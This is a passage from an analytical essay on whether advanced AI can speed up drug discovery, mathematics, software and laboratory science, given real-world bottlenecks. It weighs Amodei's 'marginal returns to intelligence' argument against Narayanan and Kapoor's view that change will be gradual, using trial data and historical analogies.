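The decline stopped in about 2010. Between 20 and 30 new drugs were approved each year then, and the number has roughly doubled since. Part of the increase comes from drugs for rare diseases, so each new drug helps fewer patients on average. Spending also rose, and Lubroth quotes Scannell as saying that the number of drugs per dollar has "bumped around flat". *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, estimates that a new drug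 costs more than $3.5 billion. It finds no sustained recovery, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large drug companies' return on research rose from 4.3 per cent in 2023 to 7.0 per cent in 2025, but much of the rise comes from GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes. Without them, Deloitte estimates that the return fell from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 2.9 per cent in 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), the number of new drug projects fell by 32 per cent over five years while research spending rose by 45 per cent, so each dollar produced less than half as many new projects. These project figures come from a data company, and they partly reflect firms being choosier about which drugs to pursue.

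AI has made the early stages of drug research faster. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug for which AI chose both the target in the body and the molecule. Its developers went from identifying the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual three to four years. In a trial of 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs, the drug improved lung function. But developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years in total, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Saving two years out of twelve makes the whole process only 1.2 times as fast.

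AI would help more if it made trials succeed more often. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 per cent of drugs from specialised AI companies advance from the second of the three trial phases, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. If the higher rate lasted and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield about 55 per cent more approved drugs, enough to make up for about six years of the decline before 2010.

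But the data are limited. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, writes that AI drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials but might lose this advantage later. One closely watched candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, failed to get beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations.

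### Mathematics, software and laboratory work

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians can't yet treat the whole collection as established. If each manuscript took two weeks to check by hand, one person would need about 28 years to check them all.

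Mathematics is close to an ideal case for a superintelligence, because a proof needs no materials, patients or waiting time. The main bottleneck is checking proofs, and the proof assistant Lean automates much of that. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI could cure diseases, which needs all three.

A computer can run a program as soon as someone has written it, but a useful software product also needs a purpose, testing and users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

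If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that about 64 per cent of the work behind a release did not speed up at all. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is a crude estimate, because the 2.8 comes from a 180 per cent rise in coding activity, which is the top of a range and isn't a direct measure of speed. Companies may also need time to reorganise the rest of their work. Slow testing is a weaker explanation for why downloads did not rise. People may just have limited time for new software.

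Laboratory work has shown the smallest gain of the three. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned beginners to do biology experiments with or without help from AI models. The help did not significantly raise the share who completed the work. A model can explain a technique, but a beginner still has to carry it out correctly. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do.

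### Can intelligence get round the bottlenecks?

The usual reply is that intelligence can remove bottlenecks as well as run into them. Amodei, who makes the most careful version of this argument, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't expect these AIs to transform the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he finds it equally implausible that they would add very little.

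He borrows a question from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he similarly asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are for a given task, meaning how much a little more intelligence would help. He lists five things that can limit those returns, some of which may become less limiting over time.

| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
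|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments can take months | Learn the same things from cells in a dish |
| Missing data | Physicists can't test rival theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems | Very little |
| People and laws | Rules for clinical trials | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Laws of physics | The speed of light | None |

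Amodei is most optimistic about biology, where he used to do research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Many of the projects behind these discoveries were small and cheap, and most didn't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

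These are good reasons to think that ingenuity is scarce in biology, but they don't establish the factor of ten. Successful scientists also attract money and talented students, which helps them succeed again, and connections look easier in hindsight than they were to make.

The benefit of a tenfold rise would also depend on how the discoveries combine with slower work. If they supply half of all progress and the other half continues independently, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. But if half of the development time for each new treatment goes to steps that nobody can shorten, making the rest ten times faster makes development only 1.8 times as fast.

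Narayanan and Kapoor recognise many of the same obstacles, but expect change to be gradual even if AI improves quickly. An invention has to become a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Engineers already know how to build something better, so more intelligence wouldn't obviously help.

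They argue that AI can't overcome such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it, and they think some should stay outside it. Amodei could accept most of this. The AI he describes gets around obstacles by working on them directly, for example by running experiments or designing better trials. The main disagreement is about how many obstacles such work could overcome and how quickly people would allow the changes.

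DeepMind's AlphaFold is some evidence that intelligence can replace experiments. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers otherwise have to work out in the laboratory, and Amodei cites it as a revolutionary breakthrough. But DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so people had to do many experiments before AlphaFold could replace any. Scannell adds that computer scientists and molecular biologists had worked together on this problem for seventy years, and that drug research became less productive during most of that time.

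COVID-19 vaccines show that some waiting times can be shortened. Companies developed, tested and won authorisation for the first ones in less than a year. They built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Biology therefore can't explain all of the 10 to 15 years that development usually takes. But the delays disappeared mainly because of money and urgency, and Deloitte notes that companies and regulators stopped making such exceptional efforts once the emergency had passed.

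It is hard to prove that a superintelligence would find no way round a particular bottleneck, since it might think of something that people haven't. But assuming that it would always find one repeats the assumption that technology can achieve any goal.

Scannell told Lubroth that using AI in drug research is more like building a modern healthcare system, where economics, rules and working habits all have to change together, than like the Apollo programme, where engineers with enough money could solve the problem. He compared it to the arrival of electricity in American factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of belts and shafts, which gained them little. Productivity rose over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt their factories to bring power to each workstation. A superintelligence might have worked out the better layout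 immediately, but the owners would still have had to pay for and build the new factories.
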